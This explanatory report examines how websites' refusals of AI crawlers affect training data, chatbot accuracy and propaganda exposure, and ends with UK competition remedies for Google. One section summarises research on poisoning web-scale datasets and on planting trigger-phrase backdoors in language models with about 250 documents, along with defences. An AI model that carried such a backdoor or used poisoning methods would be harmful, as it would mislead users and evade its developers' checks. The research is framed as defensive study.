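Fan and colleagues say it is an open question whether the gap grows with model size. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so they might lose more when text disappears. But they might also learn a fact from a single surviving copy, where a small model would need several.

Several of the same researchers worked on Apertus, a family of Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which applied this idea. The developers took the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text, read their robots.txt files in January 2025, and deleted text from sites that refused crawlers in every crawl back to 2013. According to *Apertus* (2025), this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They then trained both models on 15 trillion tokens.

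Apertus 1.5 followed in October 2026 with the same policy on refusals. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the 8-billion-parameter version leads on tests of knowledge among models of its class whose developers publish their data and code. They acknowledge that such models still trail those whose developers release the model but keep the training data private.

Apertus shows that a developer can obey refusals retroactively and still build a large, useful model. But nobody trained a second Apertus with the refused text included, so the effect of obeying refusals on its performance is unknown. Apertus could equally trail the leading models because it had less computing power or less money for the later stages of training. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original paired experiment at this size.

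### Norwegian books and newspapers

The largest effect in a controlled experiment comes from a study by Norway's National Library. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch for the same number of steps. One used a base dataset of 40 billion words, and the other added 26 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers that publishers control, along with more foreign text to keep the balance of languages. The second model scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks.

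The researchers then trained the base model further on particular kinds of text. Newspapers raised its scores by 6.37%, and nonfiction books by 3.22%. Fiction lowered them by 1.40%, though it made the model's writing more varied. Some of the gain from newspapers may come from the extra training itself, since the researchers compared the results with the base model before that training. However, extra training alone is not enough to raise scores, since fiction lowered them.

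These figures don't measure how much robots.txt refusals harm AI models. The library has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers, and much of that text was never on the open web. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English text. They suggest that the amount of earlier training may have mattered more than the quality of the new text, or that Mistral may already have been trained on similar material.

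The project also tested a real refusal by accident. After the researchers shared their results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers. The researchers removed about 1 billion words, or 2.5% of the base dataset, and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones. By contrast, adding a large national collection improved performance a good deal.

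### Losses that tests miss

A model can lose thousands of individual facts while its average score on general tests stays the same. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that removed Persian text about particular subjects from a model's training data. With every Persian sentence that mentioned a subject removed, the model scored 24.4% on one hard set of questions, about the same as the English base model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of other text barely changed accuracy. A model's knowledge of a fact depends on whether the sentences that state it remain in the training data, and the total number of tokens is a poor measure of that.

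*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes an 80-billion-parameter model, reports that adding missing web pages to the training data in trial runs raised scores on factual tests. The developers found these pages by searching for ones that answered the test questions and checking which of them the training data lacked. They did not study why the pages were missing, so this is evidence that specific pages matter, whatever keeps them out.

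Test designers can accidentally hide the loss of knowledge. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a well-known set of questions about obscure facts to make *SimpleQA Verified*. At one stage they dropped 809 of the remaining 2,664 questions, or 30.4%, because the pages with the answers belonged to publishers who had used the controls that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic offer. They reasoned that only a few websites might have those answers. A model that had lost this knowledge would not score lower on the new test.

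Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% before Haas and colleagues removed those questions and 55.0% afterwards. If the scores combine roughly like averages, it must have scored about 53% on the removed questions, so in 2025 it did nearly as well on them as on the rest. It may have learned the answers from old copies of the pages or from other sites, but neither helps with facts that first appear on a site that already refuses crawlers.

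Refusals can most obviously leave gaps in recent and local news, since a story such as a swimming pool's closure may have only one source. No standard test covers that story, so a model's general scores would be the same whether or not the article was in its training data. AliceAI's developers rely on search for rare and recent facts, which works only if the newspaper allows search crawlers.

#### Smaller languages

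English has so much web text that developers throw most of it away. For part of its training, Apertus used only the top 10% by quality of one English dataset and of text in 20 other widely used languages. Its developers applied no quality filter to the remaining languages because they have so much less text. If a good English newspaper refuses crawlers, a developer can lower the quality threshold slightly and admit other pages, but a language with only a handful of newspapers may have no unused text to replace the one that refused.

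This makes the 4% loss outside English less reassuring, because that figure is an average dominated by large languages and does not show how much text any small language lost. The Norwegian results suggest that newspapers can matter a good deal to a language of that size. But the small effect on models that started from Mistral suggests that training in English can make up for some of the missing text, at least on the skills the tests cover, though it cannot teach a model local facts such as the name of a Norwegian mayor.

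### What can make up for the loss

Developers can first look for good text that nobody has refused. Ostendorff, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl knew. Common Crawl decides how deeply to crawl a site mainly by how central it is in the web's network of links, which has little to do with the quality of its pages. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages from each site and then concentrated on the best sites collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per visit as one that treated all sites equally. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the crawl grew.

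Better processing also gets more from the pages a developer already has. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu raised average scores by about 2% over ordinary FineWeb, according to *The FineWeb Datasets*. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that filtering with a model doubled the high-quality text its pipeline kept, with similar results in training. These gains match or exceed the general losses that Fan and colleagues found.

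But filtering does not cancel out the effect of uneven refusal. If a filter keeps 80% of the reliable text and 20% of the unreliable text from the dataset with equal amounts of reliable and unreliable news, the result is 80% reliable without refusals but only 65% reliable with them. The filter improves both datasets, but to get back to 80%, the developer would have to make it stricter and keep less text.

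Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest changing how often a model sees each source. To restore an even balance in the example, a developer would show each remaining reliable article about 2.2 times for every showing of an unreliable one. That much repetition seems workable. *ReScraper* (2026) cites earlier work in which text repeated up to about four times was nearly as useful as new text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports stopping at 2.5 showings to limit memorisation. If reliable sites' refusals rose to 80%, the developer would need about 4.8 showings, more than either limit.

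Repeating text from reliable sources during training restores its share of the data but doesn't replace the missing reports. A model trained twice on one newspaper's account of a trial still has only one account of it. The developer also has to decide which sources count as reliable, and that judgement may introduce its own bias.

Licences can give AI developers the text that websites withhold from crawlers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years. Most small developers and local newspapers cannot get such deals.

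Openly licensed text is free to use, but its mix differs from that of ordinary web text. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared datasets by training identical models on them. Two of the three permissively licensed collections did worse than every curated dataset of ordinary web text. The third, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu on average, but nearly all of its gains came on two tests where training on text written as questions and instructions helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. A model's performance depended on how the text was chosen and prepared, as well as on its licence.

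Developers can also have a model rewrite poor web pages into better ones. *RePro* (2025) found that high-quality rewritten text was more useful for training than high-quality original text alone, but that combining the two worked best, and it describes the rewritten text as a complement to the original. Rewriting can turn a muddled page about swimming pools into a clear one, but if no page in the dataset mentions the council's vote, the rewritten pages will not either, unless the model makes it up.

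## Whether refusals make poisoning and propaganda easier

People who spread false claims want crawlers to collect their pages, so they have little reason to refuse them. If only reliable publishers refuse, manipulators supply a larger share of the text that reaches AI systems. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites but only 9.1% of misinformation sites refuse an AI crawler. They warn of a loop in which models learn from misinformation sites open to crawlers, people use AI to write more such pages, and crawlers collect those pages for the next models. The researchers studied the rules sites set for crawlers and make no claim about how those rules affect models' behavior.

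Some of this text is poisoning, which someone put on the web to make AI systems behave or answer in a certain way. Some is ordinary propaganda that crawlers pick up because it is plentiful and free. Refusals could help either kind, but the effect probably differs between training, where a model learns from billions of pages, and grounding, where it reads a few pages about one question.

### Poisoned training data

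In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular large training datasets and showed two ways outsiders could guarantee that malicious examples are included. Both attacks exploit changes to web pages around the time somebody collects them, and neither depends on how many honest sites a dataset contains. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. They proposed defences such as checking that a downloaded file matches the one the curators saw, and waiting before adding new content so that moderators can undo vandalism.

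Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, every clean page removed from a dataset makes poisoning slightly easier. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

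The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

Souly and colleagues also ran something close to a test of refusals. They trained the two smaller sizes of model on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and the attack worked about equally well. Obeying refusals is a much smaller change than halving the clean text. When Fan and colleagues tried it on FineWeb-Edu, it removed 8% of the tokens. In the largest model's dataset, losing 8% of the clean text would raise the poisoned share from 0.00016% to about 0.00018%, and the attacker would still need roughly 250 documents. If the attack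 depends on the number of poisoned documents and not their share, refusals hardly change this risk.

Refusals might increase the number of poisoned documents in training data if developers replace the lost pages with worse ones. But someone who needs only 250 poisoned documents can write them whether or not newspapers block crawlers.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so clean text offers some protection when it comes after the poison, but there is no evidence from the experiment that it has to be journalism. They found a similar result for fine-tuning, but developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors,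 whom robots.txt does not affect.

These experiments tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simpler goal than many attackers would have. They also provide little evidence about false beliefs, because nobody else on the web is writing about the attacker's trigger phrase, so no other text contradicts the poisoned text.

### When the share of false text may matter

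Refusals can increase the share of false claims in the text about a real event by removing true reports. Suppose 250 pages claim that the council closed a swimming pool because somebody had contaminated the water, while 5,000 pages report that it closed the pool to save money. The false pages make up about 5% of the text on the subject. If refusals remove 4,000 of the true pages, the false share rises to 20% even though nobody has written another false page. A model trained on the second mix would plausibly repeat the false claim more often, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

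*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that slanted text changes a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2 13B, a model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the Chinese government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so.

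The comparison shows that the source of the text matters when the number of documents is the same. It cannot show whether a source's influence depends on the number of its documents or on their share of the training text, because each model's extra training used only one kind of document. A cleaner test would keep the number of scripted articles fixed and vary the amount of independent reporting included with them.

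Waight and colleagues also searched CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for text that overlapped with government-scripted or officially promoted news. They found it in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Text that is rare in a dataset can therefore make up a large share of the training text on one subject. Refusals by news sites would matter most on such subjects, where few others write independently.

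The researchers suggest that state outlets have an advantage because they often publish without paywalls, while independent newspapers restrict access, but they did not measure refusals. Across 37 countries, they found that where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and the developers have not disclosed the models' training data. In a follow-up, co-author Solomon Messing found that newer models completed phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper. The newer models also completed ordinary web phrases more often, so some of the increase probably reflects better memorisation in general.

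Refusals do seem to have changed the balance among state-funded outlets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that government-controlled outlets' share of state-media pages in English FineWeb rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and attributes the latest jump to independent broadcasters opting out. Over the same period, all state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of pages in the dataset. Multiplying these figures gives a small rise for controlled outlets, from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the dataset, and a fall for independent ones from 0.22% to 0.01%. The balance therefore shifted mainly because the independent outlets' share fell.

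The figures are larger in some other languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual version. In both languages, controlled outlets publish more than half of that text. If an independent Belarusian news site refuses crawlers, a developer has few others to replace it with.

### The Pravda network

Most of the debate concerns Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own articles. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, thinks the intended readers are probably machines, partly because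 the sites are so awkward for people to use.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, drew wide attention to the network in March 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 claims, according to *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025). The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and gave inconclusive answers in another 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

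A university study found much less repetition a few weeks later. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on April 22 for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked from two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

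#### Why the two results differ

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, and told the chatbot to begin its answer with yes or no. They describe NewsGuard's prompts as obscure and designed to evade safety filters. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots' accuracy fell from 88% to 96% on well-formed questions about the news to between 19% and 70% when the question contained a subtle false premise.

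The university study also used a different mix of claims. Five of its questions came from NewsGuard's report, five concerned similarly narrow claims from Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that many news organisations had already debunked. NewsGuard's report was also online by April, which may have helped chatbots answer the five questions taken from it.

NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the university study left out, and some of them may have raised NewsGuard's average. In its August 2025 audit, Inflection's Pi had the highest rate, repeating false news claims in 57% of answers, followed by Perplexity at 47%, according to The Decoder. But ChatGPT was at 40% and Copilot at 37%, so the choice of chatbots cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies' results.

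Neither result is precise. The 416 answers in the university study come from only 13 questions, and instances of the same chatbot usually agreed with each other, so the answers contain much less information than 416 independent ones would. NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its rules for sorting answers, which makes its 33% hard to check. It also has a commercial interest in the subject because its business is rating news sources. The university figure is better documented, but it describes how chatbots handle direct questions, which people who already half-believe a rumour may not ask.

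#### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little. None of the 96 answers to broad questions cited a Pravda site. The 160 answers to narrow questions taken from NewsGuard contained 14 such citations, and the 160 answers to the researchers' own narrow questions contained 20. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots, its sites would also have appeared in answers to broad questions.

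This is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed what chatbots answer in general, but propagandists may still benefit from data voids or look for them. Lawfare describes false stories that spread across fringe sites until AI systems summarise them. Riddle argues that the university findings are compatible with NewsGuard's, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But such a network will fill some voids without aiming at them.

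A refusal can create a void for chatbots but not for human readers. If only one reliable newspaper investigates a rumour and it refuses AI search crawlers, people can still read its findings, but a chatbot that obeys the refusal may find only the rumour. The voids in the university study had a different cause. Its narrowest questions concerned details that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as 13 supposed weapons laboratories in Armenia. Reliable outlets had published nothing on these claims, so admitting crawlers would not have filled the voids.

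### Chatbot audits up to July 2026

Later audits do not show a steady trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that 20% of answers repeated false claims in July 2025. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports 35% for August, up from 18% in August 2024. It is risky to read much into a comparison of two Augusts, because the rate rose 15 percentage points between July and August 2025 alone, and each month's claims may be harder or easier than the last. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% on ten claims in January 2026.

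The most informative recent test is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

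Overall, chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false claim entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims, but Bing's summaries debunked fewer than half of theirs. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use.

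| Audit | Date | Chatbots | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published March 2025 | 10 | 15 claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions about pro-Kremlin claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard | July 2025 | 11 | False claims in the news | 20% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
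| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 | 30 questions about 15 state-backed claims | About 25% failed to debunk the claim |

NPR's 25% includes muddled answers that contained some useful warnings, so its standard is stricter than counting only answers that repeat a claim. All these audits test chatbots on known falsehoods, and none estimates how often people encounter propaganda when they ask about something else.

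### Whether refusals lead chatbots to worse sources

No published study seems to have directly tested whether chatbots cite worse sources when reliable outlets refuse them, but related findings make it plausible. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A chatbot that obeys a reliable outlet's refusal has fewer reliable sources to draw on.

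Chatbots' accuracy also depends heavily on finding the right page. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. The best answered more than 90% correctly. More than 70% of all errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source, and turning off web search lowered accuracy by 31% to 46%. The researchers note that companies with more permissive crawling agreements with the BBC had an advantage, but did not measure its size.

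When chatbots missed the right source, they did not necessarily turn to propaganda. For questions in Hindi, on which every chatbot did worst, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Wikipedia is fairly reliable but often lacked the details in the Hindi report. When a site refuses crawlers, answers about many local stories might similarly be vague or incomplete rather than malicious.

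Li and colleagues tested how one-sided sources affect language models. They asked four models, all old by 2026, 720 questions about disputed territories and supplied articles from state media. Each model was tested once with articles from only the country associated with the question's language and once with articles from all the countries claiming the territory. The mixed articles made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the bias toward one claimant, but they also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of factual accuracy. More competing sources can therefore make answers less partisan without making them more accurate, at least by that measure.

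*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined about 28,700 sources that four chat assistants had cited and rated most of them highly credible. On the war between Russia and Ukraine, it found about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them connected to Russian propaganda outlets. Perplexity cited fewer but more credible sources than the other assistants. The results may be generally good partly because publishers refuse search crawlers much less often than training crawlers.

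Comparisons between products suggest that refusals are not the main cause of bad citations. Few sites refuse bingbot, so Microsoft can read most reliable outlets. Yet Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda in the university study, and Bing's summaries did badly in NPR's test. Anthropic promises to obey refusals for all its bots, and its chatbot, Claude, had the lowest error rate in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, at 10%. If access were the main factor, Microsoft should have done better than Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the products differ in many other ways and some publishers use page tags to limit Copilot.

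Claude's failures suggest that bad sources had some influence. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim than in those where it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or they may have been all it could find on the harder questions.

#### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would need publishers to vary their refusals at random. Several fact-checking outlets could agree to toss a coin for each new article about a false claim to decide whether AI search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers may read it during its first few days. The outlets would have to enforce the refusals on their servers, because some companies do not promise to obey robots.txt when a user asks for a page. They would also have to keep copies off partner sites.

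Researchers would then ask several chatbots the same neutral and leading questions about every claim. Raters who did not know which articles were open to crawlers would rate the cited sources and the answers. They would also record whether a chatbot replaced a refused article with another reliable report, cited a worse source or said it had found nothing reliable. The last two results would affect users very differently, although both count as losing the article.

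The experiment would need about 435 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference if chatbots cited an unreliable source in 5% of answers about open articles and 10% of answers about refused ones. Asking one chatbot the same question many times could not make up for having fewer claims, because the answers would be too similar. Hiding fact-checks could also mislead real users, which is a good reason to keep the refusals short and leave out claims about urgent dangers.

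### Defences that do not depend on publishers' consent

Developers can remove known propaganda before training, whether or not reliable publishers allow crawling. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering out websites that European authorities had restricted for spreading propaganda. Pro-Kremlin material still remained in the Russian text, so the developers sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The method is crude because it also deletes honest Russian writing on those subjects.

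Lists of websites miss text that has spread to other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated news came from a known government or news site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia's references and Community Notes on X have included links to Pravda sites. A developer could also check where text originated, for instance by searching for long passages shared with known propaganda, as Waight and colleagues did. Someone would still have to distinguish a site that copies a government statement from a newspaper that quotes it critically.

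These filters are less effective against backdoors, because a new attacker's pages will not be on any list or resemble known propaganda. Integrity checks like those Carlini and colleagues proposed can detect a page that changed after curators chose it, but not one that was malicious from the start. Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences. Given their results, this would be just as necessary if every newspaper admitted every crawler.

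When grounding its answers, a chatbot can rank reliable sources above unreliable ones and warn users about the latter. Current warnings are inconsistent. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites in the university study, only one explicitly identified a site as a source of disinformation, and about a third of the rest presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Ranking may also hurt small outlets, since a good local newspaper that nobody has rated could rank below a large one that never covered the story.

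Ranking cannot help when no reliable report is available. In June 2025, chatbots repeated false claims or gave no answer 40% of the time. NewsGuard (2025) attributed this to false claims about breaking news that had spread before accurate reports appeared. In such cases a chatbot should tell the user that it has found no reliable source. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show warnings on subjects with little reliable coverage and pass those warnings to the chatbots that use their results.

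Licensed news can fill the gaps that refusals create, but only for users of the company that pays. Publishers could also keep charging for most of their work and use an allow rule in robots.txt to open only the articles that correct false claims. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

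## Competition remedies for Google's use of publishers' text

Websites that want to appear in Google Search have to allow the crawler that also supplies Google's AI features. In June 2026 the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let websites opt out of its AI features without losing their ordinary search listings. The European Commission is investigating the same practice, and an American court has rejected a similar remedy.

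### What each remedy would change

Publishers want the option to keep their text out of Google's AI answers, information about how those answers affect their traffic, and payment. Rival AI companies complain that Google gets text they have to license or do without. The remedies on offer address different parts of these complaints.

| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from AI features | Publishers must supply AI answers to stay in search | AI answers written from other sites still take readers |
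| Ban on demotion | Google could punish sites that opt out | The same loss of readers |
| Disclosure of use | Publishers choose without knowing what AI features send them | Google can still use the text without paying |
| Crawler separation | Publishers cannot see or block Google's AI crawling themselves | Google could reuse the copy it made for search |
| Compulsory payment | Google uses the text for free | Publishers may still have no way to refuse |
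| Sharing Google's index or search data | Rivals cannot match Google's search engine | Publishers gain neither control nor payment |

An opt-out removes a publisher's text from an AI Overview, but Google may still show the AI Overview. Suppose 1,000 people search for news about a local swimming pool, and 100 of them would click through to the local newspaper if there were no AI Overview. With an AI Overview, 60 click through, including 5 who use a link inside it. The 40% fall matches the experiments that Liu cites, and the other numbers are invented. A newspaper that opts out loses those 5 visits and keeps 55. It gets back to 100 only if Google then shows no AI Overview, for instance because no other site has the story. Opting out would bring in more readers only if the chance of Google showing no AI Overview were above about 11%.

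The chance may well be that high for an investigation that only one newspaper has, but it is close to zero for a story that fifty sites carry. A publisher with both kinds of story would want to opt out page by page, and would have the most bargaining power over pages that nobody else could replace.

Compulsory payment would help publishers of both kinds. But somebody would have to set the price, and if Google owed money only for the text it used, it would have a reason to write its answers from sites that charged nothing. Sharing Google's search data with rivals would help publishers only indirectly. If those rivals took enough users from Google, a publisher could block Googlebot without losing too many readers.

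### From designation to order in the United Kingdom

On October 10, 2025, the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 required it to find first that Google had substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. As the CMA has pointed out, the status does not imply that a company has acted anti-competitively. The designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for Google, without first proving that Google broke competition law. The requirements must be proportionate.

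The CMA published its proposal on January 28, 2026. Two figures in the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) help explain why publishers felt they had to let Googlebot crawl their sites. Google Search and Google's Discover feed supplied 37% of online referrals to a set of news publishers, more than all other outside sources combined. Research Google published in 2019 found that showing less detail about publishers' articles in search cut traffic to them by 45%. The reduced display was roughly what a page gets with the `nosnippet` tag, which publishers could use at the time of the proposal to keep text out of AI Overviews.

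There is reason for some caution about the 45% figure. The research came before Google put generated answers in search, and Google published it while arguing for changes to the EU's copyright directive, when it had an interest in showing how valuable its snippets were to publishers. But even a much smaller loss would have deterred most news sites.

The January proposal would have let publishers withhold their text from grounding in search, and from both training and grounding outside search, such as in the Gemini app. It did not cover training of the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. In March, Google announced that it was developing an opt-out for its AI search features. The CMA imposed the final version of the requirement on June 3, 2026. It was the first requirement the CMA had imposed on any company, and it will remain in force until October 10, 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes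 it.

### What Google has to do

The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls over training and grounding, inside and outside search. For grounding inside search, publishers must be able to withhold a directory, such as `/investigations/`, or a single page. Google had until December 3, 2026, to comply with most of the requirement and has until March 3, 2027, to offer page-level control.

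Google had opposed page-level control, telling the CMA that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly and that users would get an inconsistent service. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the final decision, rejects the first point for lack of evidence and notes that Google's existing tags already offer page-level choices. Publishers would also be more likely to use a control that let them exclude only some of their pages.

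#### Fine-tuning

The main addition after January concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected text. Publishers warned that if they withheld articles from grounding, Google could still get much of the benefit by fine-tuning its search models on the same articles. Google replied that fine-tuning was unrelated to publishers' loss of traffic. It also said that excluding text could make it worse at judging which pages were relevant, because it used the same models for tasks such as ranking.

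Google later told the CMA that it could exclude text from the fine-tuning of models used only to write AI answers in search if publishers had withheld that text through Google-Extended, its control token for AI training. The CMA then required it to do so. Eli Collins of Google DeepMind had said in court in 2025 that Google's search organisation could train on text that publishers had withheld from DeepMind. The new requirement should close that gap for new text.

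The order covers any model that writes answers in AI Overviews or AI Mode, while Google's assurance covered models used only for that. If one model both writes answers and ranks pages, the order would cover it but the assurance might not, and the CMA would have to decide whether Google was complying.

Google-Extended also governs grounding in the Gemini app, so a newspaper that uses it to keep its articles out of the training of search models can no longer be a source for Gemini's answers and loses any visits those answers bring. Publishers asked for separate controls. Google objected that sites would be "free-riding" if they took traffic from grounding but refused the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not order separate controls because it had seen no evidence that its aims required them.

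#### Text from other sources

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* bar Google from getting around a site's opt-out by, for example, knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. But they allow Google to take the site's text from open-source datasets that obtained it legally. If a local newspaper disallows Google-Extended but admits Common Crawl's CCBot, Google may be able to train on the newspaper's articles through a public dataset.

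Many publishers objected to this exception, partly because the legality of some of these datasets is in dispute. The CMA answered that anyone can use such datasets, so access to them does not depend on Google's position in search. That is a fair answer to a complaint about competition, but it leaves the newspaper with only partial control over whether Google uses its text. The newspaper can also disallow CCBot, but this only affects pages that Common Crawl has not yet collected.

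#### No demotion

Google must not penalise a site for opting out, for instance by ranking it lower in ordinary results or removing its snippets. The CMA judges this by Google's purpose, so Google must not use a ranking signal in order to push down sites that have opted out. But the CMA accepts that some indirect effects on ranking may be unavoidable. If fewer people found a newspaper through AI Overviews, fewer might link to its articles, and its ranking might slip without any breach by Google. The newspaper would have trouble telling this from a penalty.

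On June 17, the CMA imposed a second requirement, the *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). It gives some further protection by requiring Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside its AI features.

#### Disclosure and attribution

Google must explain how it uses publishers' text for training and grounding, and what each control covers. It must also tell each publisher how often its text appeared in AI features, how many people clicked through, and what percentage that was. The CMA expects Google to provide a way to identify those clicks, so publishers can check in their own records whether the visitors stayed to read or subscribed.

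Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said that people move between the two while asking about the same thing, and that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare. The CMA let Google combine the figures. Publishers will therefore not learn whether AI Mode, where users can hold a conversation, sends them fewer readers than AI Overviews do.

Google must take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly and accurately and give users a way to reach them. The CMA dropped a draft proposal to tie attribution to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, which is hard to determine with a language model. It also dropped a proposal that Google publish a measure of how accurate its answers are, because it feared this would disadvantage Google when competitors did not have to do the same. The CMA declined to require a special complaints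 process for wrongly attributed text.

#### Where the order applies

The controls, disclosure and attribution apply to AI output that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. An Irish newspaper can therefore use the order to keep its text out of AI Overviews shown to readers in Leeds, but not in Dublin. The ban on penalties is not limited to the UK. The CMA added it partly because publishers might fear that Google would demote them abroad for opting out in Britain.

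### Google's setting and the December deadline

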